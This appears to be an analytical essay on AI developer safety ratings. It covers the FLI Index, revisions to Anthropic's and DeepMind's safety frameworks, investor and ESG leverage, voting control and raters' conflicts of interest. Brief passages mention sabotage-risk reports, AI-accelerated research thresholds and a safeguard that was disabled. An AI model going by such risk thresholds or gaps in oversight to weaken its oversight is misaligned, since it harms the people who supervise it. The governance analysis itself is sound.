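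Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other protocols, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since the measures would protect society much less if only some companies took them. FLI's reviewers consider the original pause commitment effectively void. They find that Meta has also retreated from its February 2025 promise to stop developing any model that reached its most serious risk level.

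If each company pledges to hold back only while its competitors do, a change by one company can release all the others from their pledges, even though their written policies stay the same. A rater who checks only whether Google DeepMind has altered its own framework would miss this.

The largest of these changes barely shows in the Index's total scores, with Anthropic's falling by 0.01 between the editions before and after version 3.0. The reviewers noticed the change, since their first recommendation to the company is to reverse it. They may have thought that the new policy's other features, such as regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, made up for much of the loss, or gains in other domains may have offset it.

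Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. It had stated in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be made safe. A rater should credit the delay when grading Anthropic's conduct but not when grading its commitments, because Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes and has no obligation to do the same next time.

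### Policies that companies do not follow

A company can also depart from a policy without changing it, and comparing versions won't reveal this. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several failures to follow its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. In the same update it extended the deadline to six months so that its staff would not have to rush, which meant that anyone checking the late tests against the new text would have found them on time.

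San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an Argentine news report on one of Anthropic's risk assessments, describes a more serious lapse. A safeguard meant to catch dangerous biology questions was off for some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models by this route. Anthropic later rechecked the messages and found 1,197 conversations of possible concern, but no clear case of meaningful help towards a weapon. It raised its estimate of the risk because it had believed the safeguard was on. FLI published two editions of its Index while the safeguard was off, and its reviewers could hardly have known about a fault the company itself had missed.

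It is sometimes hard to tell whether a company has broken its policy or changed it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under the third level without doing so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said it had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

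When a company revises its policies, raters need a rule for which version to grade its conduct against. The version in force at the time seems right for judging whether the company keeps its word, but it is a poor test of whether its standards have slipped. A rater who wants to know both has to keep the old versions and compare the company's conduct with each.

### Policies that models outgrow

A policy can become inadequate even if the company follows it fully. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy doesn't mention cyber operations, which earlier versions listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have thought cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, according to FLI, the company's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks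 for them. Anthropic's summaries of the next three versions mention no new cyber threshold. The company did restrict access to Mythos, which was more than its policy required, but a grade based on the policy would have reflected neither the danger nor the precaution.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows the same problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, it replaced that threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

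By November the new threshold was also in doubt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that evaluators at METR, using internal data and staff interviews, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's baseline is 2024 and 2025 instead of 2018 to 2024, so the two measures don't match exactly. In the risk assessment that San Juan 8 describes, Anthropic judged that Claude could not yet double the pace of progress by itself. Even so, a framework that deserved a B- in June could deserve a lower grade in November, even if its wording hadn't changed.

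Better testing won't fully solve this, because tests also take time. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A rater who waits for the strongest evidence will often be grading a model that the company has already replaced.

### Dates, change logs and triggers

The easiest remedy is to print the policy version, the model and the evidence date beside each grade. A label such as "B-, version 3.3, evidence to 3 June 2026" would take up little space, and a reader in December would know what to check. It would also help when two raters disagree, since they may have read different versions.

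Change logs make that check easier, and Anthropic's is a useful example. For most versions, the company publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also preserves old safety goals with their original wording and dates. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. Outsiders can see from this that the company met its deadline, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

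The company that writes the change log also decides which changes to emphasise. Obsolete found that Anthropic's main version history did not mention that the company had dropped its promise about the fourth level. That change appeared only in a marked-up file linked from the page. Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision, but a security specialist might disagree, because it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people third-level security had to stop, in the same month that Anthropic first put that level into effect. Raters should save each version and compare the full texts, which software can do in seconds.

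Credit agencies can also put a borrower's rating under review after an important event, before they have worked out a new rating. A rater of AI developers could do the same when a developer weakens a commitment that counted toward its grade, releases a much more capable model, or discloses a serious incident. Reviewers could then regrade only the affected domain.

The triggers have to be selective, because if all nine companies revised their policies as often as Anthropic, there would be about 23 revisions a year, far too many for seven volunteers to consider properly. Companies that share more information would also trigger most of the reviews. METR could report on Anthropic's pace because Anthropic gave it access, while a secretive developer could speed up just as much without triggering a review. A rater could partly offset this by also putting a grade under review when a company has published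 nothing new about its safeguards for, say, six months.

### Comparing this year's grades with last year's

Even if a rater keeps its grades current, readers can follow a company over time only if the grades mean the same thing each year. Refinitiv, a large data provider, changed its ESG scoring method and rewrote the past scores of many companies. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared copies of the same historical scores downloaded at different times. Higher scores were linked to better share returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data.

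A researcher who saw only the new data might conclude that the ratings had helped investors pick good shares, even though the scores did not exist when investors would have needed them. A rater of AI developers could mislead readers in the same way if it learned of a serious incident, added an indicator for the weakness behind it, and recalculated its old grades. The company would appear to have had a poor grade all along, and the rater would appear to have foreseen the problem. FLI's July report rightly repeats its December 2025 grades unchanged. A rater that wants to recalculate old grades should publish the new versions separately, with the date of the recalculation.

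Stable indicators help too, but even small changes to them can matter when scores are close. In July, FLI added two indicators to Current Harms, bringing the total to nine. Suppose a reviewer weights all nine equally and gives a company a C, or 2.0 points, on the seven old ones and an F on both new ones. The domain score falls from 2.0 to about 1.56 and the overall score falls by 0.07, even though the company has not changed. That drop is as large as Google DeepMind's between the two editions, and larger than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. FLI could show how much of a change comes from the new indicators by asking reviewers for two grades in that domain, one on the old indicators alone.

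Keeping the same indicators for years also has a drawback, because a question that was useful in 2024 may be trivial by 2027. Broad questions last longer than narrow ones. For example, "What would make this company stop, and who decides?" will still make sense when every current benchmark is obsolete, though reviewers will need more judgement to grade the answer.

### AI Lab Watch and the cost of upkeep

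Small projects struggle to keep up this work. AI Lab Watch is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman assessed what leading AI companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. In July 2026, FLI praised the site's detail but gave its last update as 15 September 2025. His other site, on companies' claims about the safety of their models, was last updated two weeks before AI Lab Watch. A visitor to AI Lab Watch in July 2026 would have found nothing about the four versions of Anthropic's policy published that year.

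FLI could still use the site's record of technical safety research in its own Existential Safety domain, but its staff had to add the papers published since the last update and cover the companies that the site had left out. Unlike a list of papers, which stays accurate but becomes incomplete, a grade for a company's current safeguards can become wrong, and a reader can't tell from the grade alone whether anyone is still checking it. A rater with little money would do better to grade a few commitments and recheck them every month than to publish a broad scorecard that it can't maintain.

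## Investors as users of ratings

ESG ratings depend on investors to act on them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were not publicly traded before June 2026. Anthropic and xAI's parent company have since listed, so shareholders might now be able to give AI safety grades some of the influence of ESG ratings.

### How ESG ratings reach companies

An investor mandate can oblige a fund to act on a rating. For instance, a church endowment might forbid its manager to hold any company that a certain rater places in the worst category. If the rater downgrades one of the fund's holdings to that category, the manager has to sell it, whatever he or she thinks of the shares.

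Sustainalytics, the ESG rater owned by Morningstar, sells controversy ratings that score companies from 1 to 5 for harmful incidents, with 5 the worst. Investors use them to screen companies out of portfolios and to decide how to vote, according to Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* (2025). Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Expanding ESG Transparency in Private Markets* (2026) puts the assets of sustainable funds at about $3.51 trillion in May 2026, and most of these funds exclude companies over controversies.

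Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that ESG and environmental funds attracted about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025. That loss is only about 2 percent of $3.51 trillion, so most of the money remains invested, though the two sources may not count the same funds. Investor pressure on companies seems to have faded faster. Amanda Urquiza, a lawyer who advises companies before they list, told Fortune that big institutional investors have "kind of pulled away" from pressing companies on sustainability.

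An index fund holds whatever its index contains. If an ESG index drops a company with a bad rating, every fund that copies the index sells the shares, but ratings don't affect which companies an ordinary index includes. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal, which would be around 10 December. If Nasdaq adds it, funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever grade FLI gives the company. Ten state attorneys general raised this problem about OpenAI in May, telling the US securities regulator that state pensions would likely be "forced buyers" of the company once pooled funds held it, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

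Shareholders can also vote on directors and shareholder proposals, or talk privately with managers, which investors call engagement. Index funds rely on voting and engagement because they can't credibly threaten to sell.

### What exclusion costs a company

Supporters of ESG investing often argue that a bad rating raises a company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer its investors. If fewer investors want the shares, the price falls and the company raises less money from each new share it sells. Critics doubt that the effect is large, because investors who don't care about the rating can buy the shares that others sell.

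A textbook model of portfolio choice gives a rough idea of the size. When some investors refuse to hold a company, the rest have to hold more of it than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the added risk:

$$\Delta = \gamma\, w\, \sigma^2\, \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in the company's cost of capital, $\gamma$ is how strongly investors dislike risk, $w$ is the company's fraction of the whole market, $\sigma^2$ is the part of its risk that other stocks cannot offset, and $s$ is the fraction of all invested money that excludes the company. If a company makes up 1 percent of the market, with $\gamma = 3$ and $\sigma$ = 40 percent a year, and investors with 3 percent of the money exclude it, its cost of capital rises by about 0.015 percentage points. On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from the public in November, that would be about $12 million a year,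 compared with revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone.

If investors with half of all the money took part in the exclusion, the cost of capital would rise by 0.48 percentage points, or about $390 million a year on the same sum. Very wide participation would therefore be needed before a finance director noticed the effect. The model leaves out publicity, which may concern a company more than the added cost.

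Frontier AI developers should be more sensitive than most companies to the cost of raising money, because they need so much of it. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, compared with revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Lenders already use credit ratings that affect this price. Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Pension funds and insurers often have strict rules against buying bonds rated below investment grade, so one notch can determine whether they lend to Anthropic. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rate SpaceX, xAI's parent, investment grade. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cites a Financial Times report that two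 banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying the agencies to give both companies investment-grade ratings once they list. Banks have no comparable reason to care whether FLI gives Anthropic a C+ or a B-.

Credit ratings can't replace safety grades, because a credit analyst has no reason to distinguish a default from a disaster that leaves nobody to collect the debt. The blogger Zvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

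### Who controls the listed developers

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company and the owner of xAI, listed on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November at $83. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. OpenAI has not yet listed, but GlobalCapital expects it to in 2027.

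Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, but its share classes don't give these investors control. The table is based on The Tech Portal and Zvi's reading of the prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Votes on ordinary matters, always less than half of the total |
| N | Google and Amazon, among others | None, though a buyer gets a Class A share |
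| F | The seven co-founders, who hold one share together | 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one share | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees, largely in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters only |

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together, and issuing more Class A shares won't change this. They also can't outvote the trust when it chooses its four directors. Google and Amazon each own nonvoting stakes worth more than $100 billion. As Zvi reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders' share will eventually expire, and he expects the trust to run the company then.

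Musk has more control over SpaceX. He holds about 82 percent of the votes with less than half of the equity, according to Morningstar Sustainalytics. The Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Joins Coalition Urging SpaceX to Strengthen Governance Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that his Class B shares carry ten votes each and that their holders have a separate right to elect and remove 51 percent of the board. Only Class B holders can remove Musk from the board or his executive posts, and he owns 93.6 percent of that class.

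Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. The company has lost around $80 billion on its virtual reality division since 2020, despite shareholders' doubts. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also gave its founders extra votes to keep them in control after it listed. Only 7.2 percent of the listed companies in Morningstar Sustainalytics' ESG ratings have shares with unequal votes.

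This matters for anyone who hopes shareholders will enforce a safety grade. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from a US group that presses investors to use their votes, counts 18 AI-related shareholder proposals that went to a vote in 2025. Eight won more than 20 percent of independent votes, and five of those won more than 30 percent. The next table shows total support for a proposal if the controlling holder votes against it.

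| Support among other shareholders | No controlling holder | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 49.9% | 18% |

A shareholder proposal that fails can still embarrass a board, particularly if most independent shareholders voted for it. But a founder who doesn't mind the embarrassment can ignore the vote for as long as the share structure gives them control.

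Giving shareholders more power would not necessarily make AI developers safer. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model 11 days after it listed, and its public shareholders could not have voted the decision down, though some may well have wanted to. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation holds a veto on safety and security matters. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if this structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the state attorneys general to modify the agreement behind it. If the agreement were modified for that reason, investors would have weakened a safeguard by offering a lower price.

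Investors have the most leverage before a company lists, while it still wants their money. WeWork, an office-rental company, withdrew its listing in 2019 after investors objected to its super-voting shares and business model. But this leverage disappears when enough other people want to buy. A coalition of public investors asked SpaceX to list with a single class of voting shares, or at least set an end date for the extra votes. SpaceX did neither. SOC Investment Group, a US shareholder-engagement organisation, pressed Morgan Stanley, one of Anthropic's underwriters, to postpone the listing, then published a letter on 10 November urging prospective investors to be cautious. Nine days later Anthropic listed above its original price range and sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million.

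### ESG ratings of AI developers

In May 2026, Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026) extended its controversy research to large private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, shortly before the first listings. In its June report, none of the three had an incident above Category 2 on the five-point scale, so a fund that excluded companies only for severe controversies could have bought all three.

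One reason for the mild scores is the way Sustainalytics measures financial risk. For an unlisted company, it compares the likely cost of an incident with the company's market value. A $5 billion legal bill would be about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's value in the report ($842 billion) and 41 percent of Mistral's ($12.2 billion). This is a reasonable way to judge whether shareholders can absorb the bill, but a higher valuation does not reduce the harm to other people. A developer's valuation also tends to rise as its models become more capable and potentially more dangerous.

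Sustainalytics also scores the impact of incidents on other people, but the incidents it records mostly involve ordinary harms. These are serious, but a rater of catastrophic risk would learn little from them. OpenAI accounts for over 70 percent of the group's intellectual property controversies, which come largely from lawsuits by authors and journalists. It is also the only company in the group with incidents listed under a product's social impact, because of allegations that misuse of ChatGPT contributed to harmful events. Meta, which has been public for longer, is in Category 4 for impact because of harm to users of its platforms, including young people.

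The June report used incident data from 8 May, before the test intrusions became public. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) later compared Anthropic and OpenAI on six dimensions, including "risk and safety". It draws on the government order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model and on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Its stated aim is to help investors spot governance and regulatory risk before it affects revenue or profit margins. It thus treats safety mainly as a financial risk to the company, much as MSCI's ratings do.

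*Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that researchers and investors were raising concerns about the company. The introduction describes these concerns as ESG risks in the company's business model and financials. That description gives no reason to think that anyone had scored the chance of a catastrophe, although "high risk" sounds like a verdict on how dangerous Anthropic is. Neither the headline nor the introduction identifies who gave the label or on what criteria.

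Other assessments that year were much more favorable. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8, and called Anthropic the highest-quality AI company approaching public markets. These assessments need not conflict, because an excellent business can still carry high ESG risk. But an investor who saw only one would get a very different impression from someone who saw only the other.

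Much of the ESG discussion around Anthropic's listing was about energy and water. Blaine Townsend of Bailard, a wealth manager, told Raimonde in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that his firm checks an AI company's environmental disclosures for its water use, its energy use, and whether its data centres are in communities that already suffer from pollution. Greenpeace accused Anthropic of asking ordinary investors to help throw the planet into a "climate furnace", according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*. Investors have good financial reasons to watch these issues. Local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of US data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality*. ESG raters also have years of experience measuring emissions and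 water use, but none measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### What organised investors ask for

The largest investor group in this area is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. It had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management in November 2025, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). That figure covers all their assets, most of which have nothing to do with AI developers. The coalition asks technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI, show how they apply them, and assess the effects on human rights. A developer could do all of this well and still have no plan for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

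*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports considerable interest among investors in doing more. It draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most participants worked in stewardship, which handles voting and engagement at an investment firm. The roundtables covered what investors could try to achieve and what help they would need. These are early questions, and investors did not commit to anything by attending.

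Written policies are better evidence of what investors will do. Majority Action checked the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers and the 25 largest US public pension funds, and found that none of the 50 explicitly mentions AI. Some smaller US funds and several European investors have gone further.

| Investor | What it expects of companies | When it may vote against a director |
|---|---|---|
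| San Francisco Employees' Retirement System | Sufficient AI oversight, and disclosure of the board's role | After poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders |
| Vermont Pension Investment Commission | Responsible AI governance, and disclosure of the board's role | After poor oversight has materially affected shareholders |
| Railpen (UK) | Accountability for AI's social and environmental effects | On evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance |

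The US policies would apply too late to help prevent a catastrophe. San Francisco's fund generally won't base votes on AI oversight until there has been a material incident. This is sensible for a biased hiring tool, because the fund can punish the board after the first failure and expect it to do better, but a mass-casualty attack might leave no useful second chance. Railpen's trigger covers harm to people outside the company, but it also depends on evidence of an impact.

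Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager L&G have each published expectations for AI. Majority Action reports that both want companies to consider risks to society as well as to the business, to obtain independent assessments and audits, and to take extra measures with systems that could pose particularly severe risks. A fund could apply these standards to catastrophic risk as written, although their examples are closer to everyday harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy.

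Some funds have AI policies under which they could vote against a director, so the sceptics' claim that no investor mandate covers AI safety is too strong. The claim is nearly right for catastrophic risk, though, since none of the passages that Majority Action quotes from the three pension policies in the table mentions it.

US investors who wanted to change this would meet political resistance. In July 2025, 26 state financial officers told asset managers not to use index funds for activist voting or engagement. The Utah State Treasurer's *Letter from 26 State Financial Officers to Asset Managers Regarding Fiduciary Duty* (2025) also objects to managers who treat uncertain future harms as certain and catastrophic to justify immediate action. The officers' example was climate change, for which there are long temperature records and measurable damage. A manager who voted against directors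 over the risk of an AI catastrophe would be more open to this objection, because no such catastrophe has happened.

### How much shareholders stand to lose

Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, including a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus for them. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to inform buyers about risks to their money, but shareholders can lose far less than the public.

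Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a new precaution would halve that chance. The public saves, on average,

$$0.005 \times \$10\ \text{trillion} = \$50\ \text{billion a year}$$

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Even if the disaster would bankrupt the company, they save

$$0.005 \times \$1.5\ \text{trillion} = \$7.5\ \text{billion a year}$$

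If the precaution costs $20 billion a year, society has a net gain of $30 billion, but the shareholders have a net loss of $12.5 billion. A manager who served only the shareholders' financial interests would therefore reject it.

The gap depends on how large the harm is relative to the company. The next table uses the same company and the same halving of the risk, and assumes the company has to pay for the harm until it runs out of money.

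| Harm if the disaster happens | Public's expected saving per year | Shareholders' expected saving per year | Shareholders' saving as a share of the public's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $7.5 billion | 15% |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | $7.5 billion | 1.5% |

Shareholders have the right incentive to prevent disasters that the company can pay for, but a very weak incentive to prevent the worst ones. Their incentive would be even weaker if victims couldn't prove which company's model was responsible, or if the courts took so long that the company kept most of its value. Managers may care about more than the share price. Anthropic's founders, for example, control the votes, and they would go through the disaster too and might not survive it.

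An ESG rating that measures financial risk to the company would have the same gap even if the rater estimated every probability correctly. For the $10 trillion disaster, it would reflect at most 15 percent of the harm. It would also be hard to tell from the share price whether investors had noticed the precaution, which is worth 0.5 percent of the company's value a year. By comparison, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent on their second day of trading.

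### Whether diversified funds close the gap

A common argument is that big funds own shares in almost every listed company, so they bear much of the damage that one company does to the others. A pension fund that owns 1 percent of Anthropic may also own 1 percent of the airlines, insurers and banks that an AI catastrophe would hurt. Such a fund should want Anthropic to be safer than Anthropic's own value alone would justify.

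Take the $10 trillion disaster again and suppose that $1.5 trillion of the loss falls on the developer's shareholders, $3 trillion on the shareholders of other listed companies, and the remaining $5.5 trillion on people and governments in ways that no share price reflects. Halving the risk is now worth

$$0.005 \times (\$1.5 + \$3)\ \text{trillion} = \$22.5\ \text{billion a year}$$

to shareholders as a whole. A fund that owns 1 percent of every company would save $225 million a year, and its part of the $20 billion precaution would cost $200 million. It should vote for the precaution, while an investor who owned only the developer should vote against. The reply is therefore right about the direction and, with these numbers, closes about a third of the gap between $7.5 billion and $50 billion. The diversified fund would still oppose a precaution that cost $30 billion, though the public would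 gain from it.

The calculation also assumes that the fund can persuade the company to take the precaution. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, the expected value of trying falls from $225 million to $225,000 a year, which might pay for one analyst. A chance that low is plausible when the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. Investors can share the cost by forming a coalition, but the founders could still outvote them.

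Diversified funds also own the companies that profit from the AI boom. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutional investors in which 96 percent were investing in AI-related opportunities, from chips and cloud computing to energy. The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale included Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and Alphabet, which are among the largest holdings of many index funds. If a precaution slowed the whole industry and took 1 percent off $10 trillion of AI-related shares, diversified owners would lose $100 billion at once, more than four times the $22.5 billion they would save each year. A fund might then have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown that made its pensioners safer.

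Judging by their voting policies, few funds seem to reason as diversified owners. Railpen treats AI as a risk to the whole economic system, an approach Majority Action describes as typical of the leading European and UK funds. The pioneering US funds, San Francisco and Vermont, instead consider how AI could affect the value of each company by itself. The law probably explains part of this difference, since US fund managers work under a narrower view of their duty to clients.

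Diversified funds could have more influence over companies that still need their money. For example, *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that New York State's pension fund doesn't want the two companies to follow SpaceX to Texas, where the law allowed SpaceX to restrict shareholders' rights. Before OpenAI lists, funds could make similar demands about safety, such as keeping the foundation's veto and publishing an independent audit of the company's safety framework. They could also set conditions for buying Anthropic's bonds, since even funds that must hold its shares to track an index can choose whether to lend. But Anthropic may not need to borrow for a while, because it has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and nearly $70 billion of commitments due within a year.

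## Raters that also campaign on AI

Before a pension fund votes against a director because of a safety grade, its managers will want to know who gave the grade and what that rater stands to gain from it. FLI takes no money from the companies it grades, so it avoids the best-known problem with credit rating agencies. But it also campaigns for laws that would restrict those companies, and bad grades support its argument for those laws.

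### Commercial and advocacy conflicts

A rater has a commercial conflict of interest if its income depends on the companies it rates or on their investors. It has an advocacy conflict if it wants a policy that a particular rating would help bring about. Either conflict can affect a rating at four points.

| Stage | Rater with a commercial conflict | Rater with an advocacy conflict |
|---|---|---|
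| Choosing indicators | Leaves out practices that its customers neglect | Gives credit for supporting its own causes |
| Setting weights | Favours paperwork that customers can easily supply | Favours the danger it campaigns about |
| Grading | Gives customers the benefit of the doubt | Treats missing evidence as bad practice |
| Publicity | Says little about poor results | Leads with the worst results |

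Commercial conflicts usually make grades too generous. Advocacy conflicts usually make them too harsh, although an advocate may go easy on a company that supports its cause. A simple formula separates general harshness from favouritism:

$$S_i = q_i + a + f_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the score company $i$ deserves, $a$ is how harsh or generous the rater is towards every company, and $f_i$ is any favour the rater shows company $i$ in particular. When a reader compares two companies, $a$ cancels out, so a rater that is too harsh on every company can still rank them correctly, and only favouritism changes the order.

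The grades themselves would still be wrong. If FLI's reviewers were 0.3 points too harsh on all nine companies in July 2026, Anthropic would deserve 2.96, a B-, instead of 2.66, and the finding that no company did better than a C+ would be false.

An advocate also has a reason to be accurate. Nobody has to use FLI's grades, so the grades influence companies only as long as journalists, officials and the companies' own staff think they are fair.

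### FLI's campaigns and money

*Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced on 9 February that FLI could spend up to $8 million to rally support for regulating AI, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, accused Silicon Valley companies of creating technology "designed not to help us, but to replace us". The campaign's web page, *Protect what's human*, accuses Big Tech of racing to build "uncontrollable" systems. Ten weeks after the launch, FLI emailed the companies its survey for the July Index.

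FLI also organised the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

The institute uses the Index to argue for regulation. In announcing the December 2025 grades, Cumming quoted FLI's Max Tegmark complaining that US AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants", and mentioned the Superintelligence Statement. Three days later, in an interview about the grades in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark called for "an FDA for AI", which would require companies to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. But he also praised Google for being more open about its whistleblower policy.

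The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances*. It spent $26.7 million of this on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The accounts list spending by type, so they don't show how much went to the Index. FLI refuses donations from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples.

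Most of FLI's money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. FLI raised only $624,714 in 2023 and covered most of the rest of its costs from Buterin's gift. Buterin has no say in FLI's decisions and has distanced himself from its current politics. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he worries large political campaigns on AI could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. Because FLI has so much money, it doesn't need to please donors with alarming grades, and donors can do little to restrain it.

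### Directors with ties to the companies

Jaan Tallinn, one of five directors listed in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Our people*, led an early investment round in which Anthropic raised $124 million. Anthropic leads the Index and is now worth over $1 trillion. FLI says that Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, but it does not say on its finances page whether he still owns any Anthropic shares.

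Tallinn is also a former investor director of DeepMind and a board member of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*. The Center's benchmarks are one of the nine indicators under Current Harms. If reviewers weight the nine equally, the benchmarks make up about 1.9 percent of a company's total score, or at most 0.08 points. Another Future of Life Institute director, Victoria Krakovna, was a research scientist at DeepMind according to a 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, though she may have left since.

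Directors don't grade companies, and there is no sign that these ties affected the results. Musk's company xAI received an F in July, even though he paid for FLI's first grant programme in AI safety. Still, a fund manager would expect a credit agency to disclose whether a director owned shares in its top-rated company, and FLI should do the same.

### The seven reviewers

Six of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers work at universities: Stuart Russell, Yi Zeng, Robert Trager, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, a youth-led organisation that advocates AI regulation. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It evidently means commercial conflicts, because Encode campaigns on one of the subjects under review.

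Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. FLI's evidence sheets list which company leaders signed that statement, under an indicator for openness about extreme risks. Having initiated the statement, Krueger is probably not the best reviewer to decide how much credit a signature deserves. Krueger may not have graded that domain, since individual reviewers covered only some of the six domains, but FLI doesn't disclose who graded which ones.

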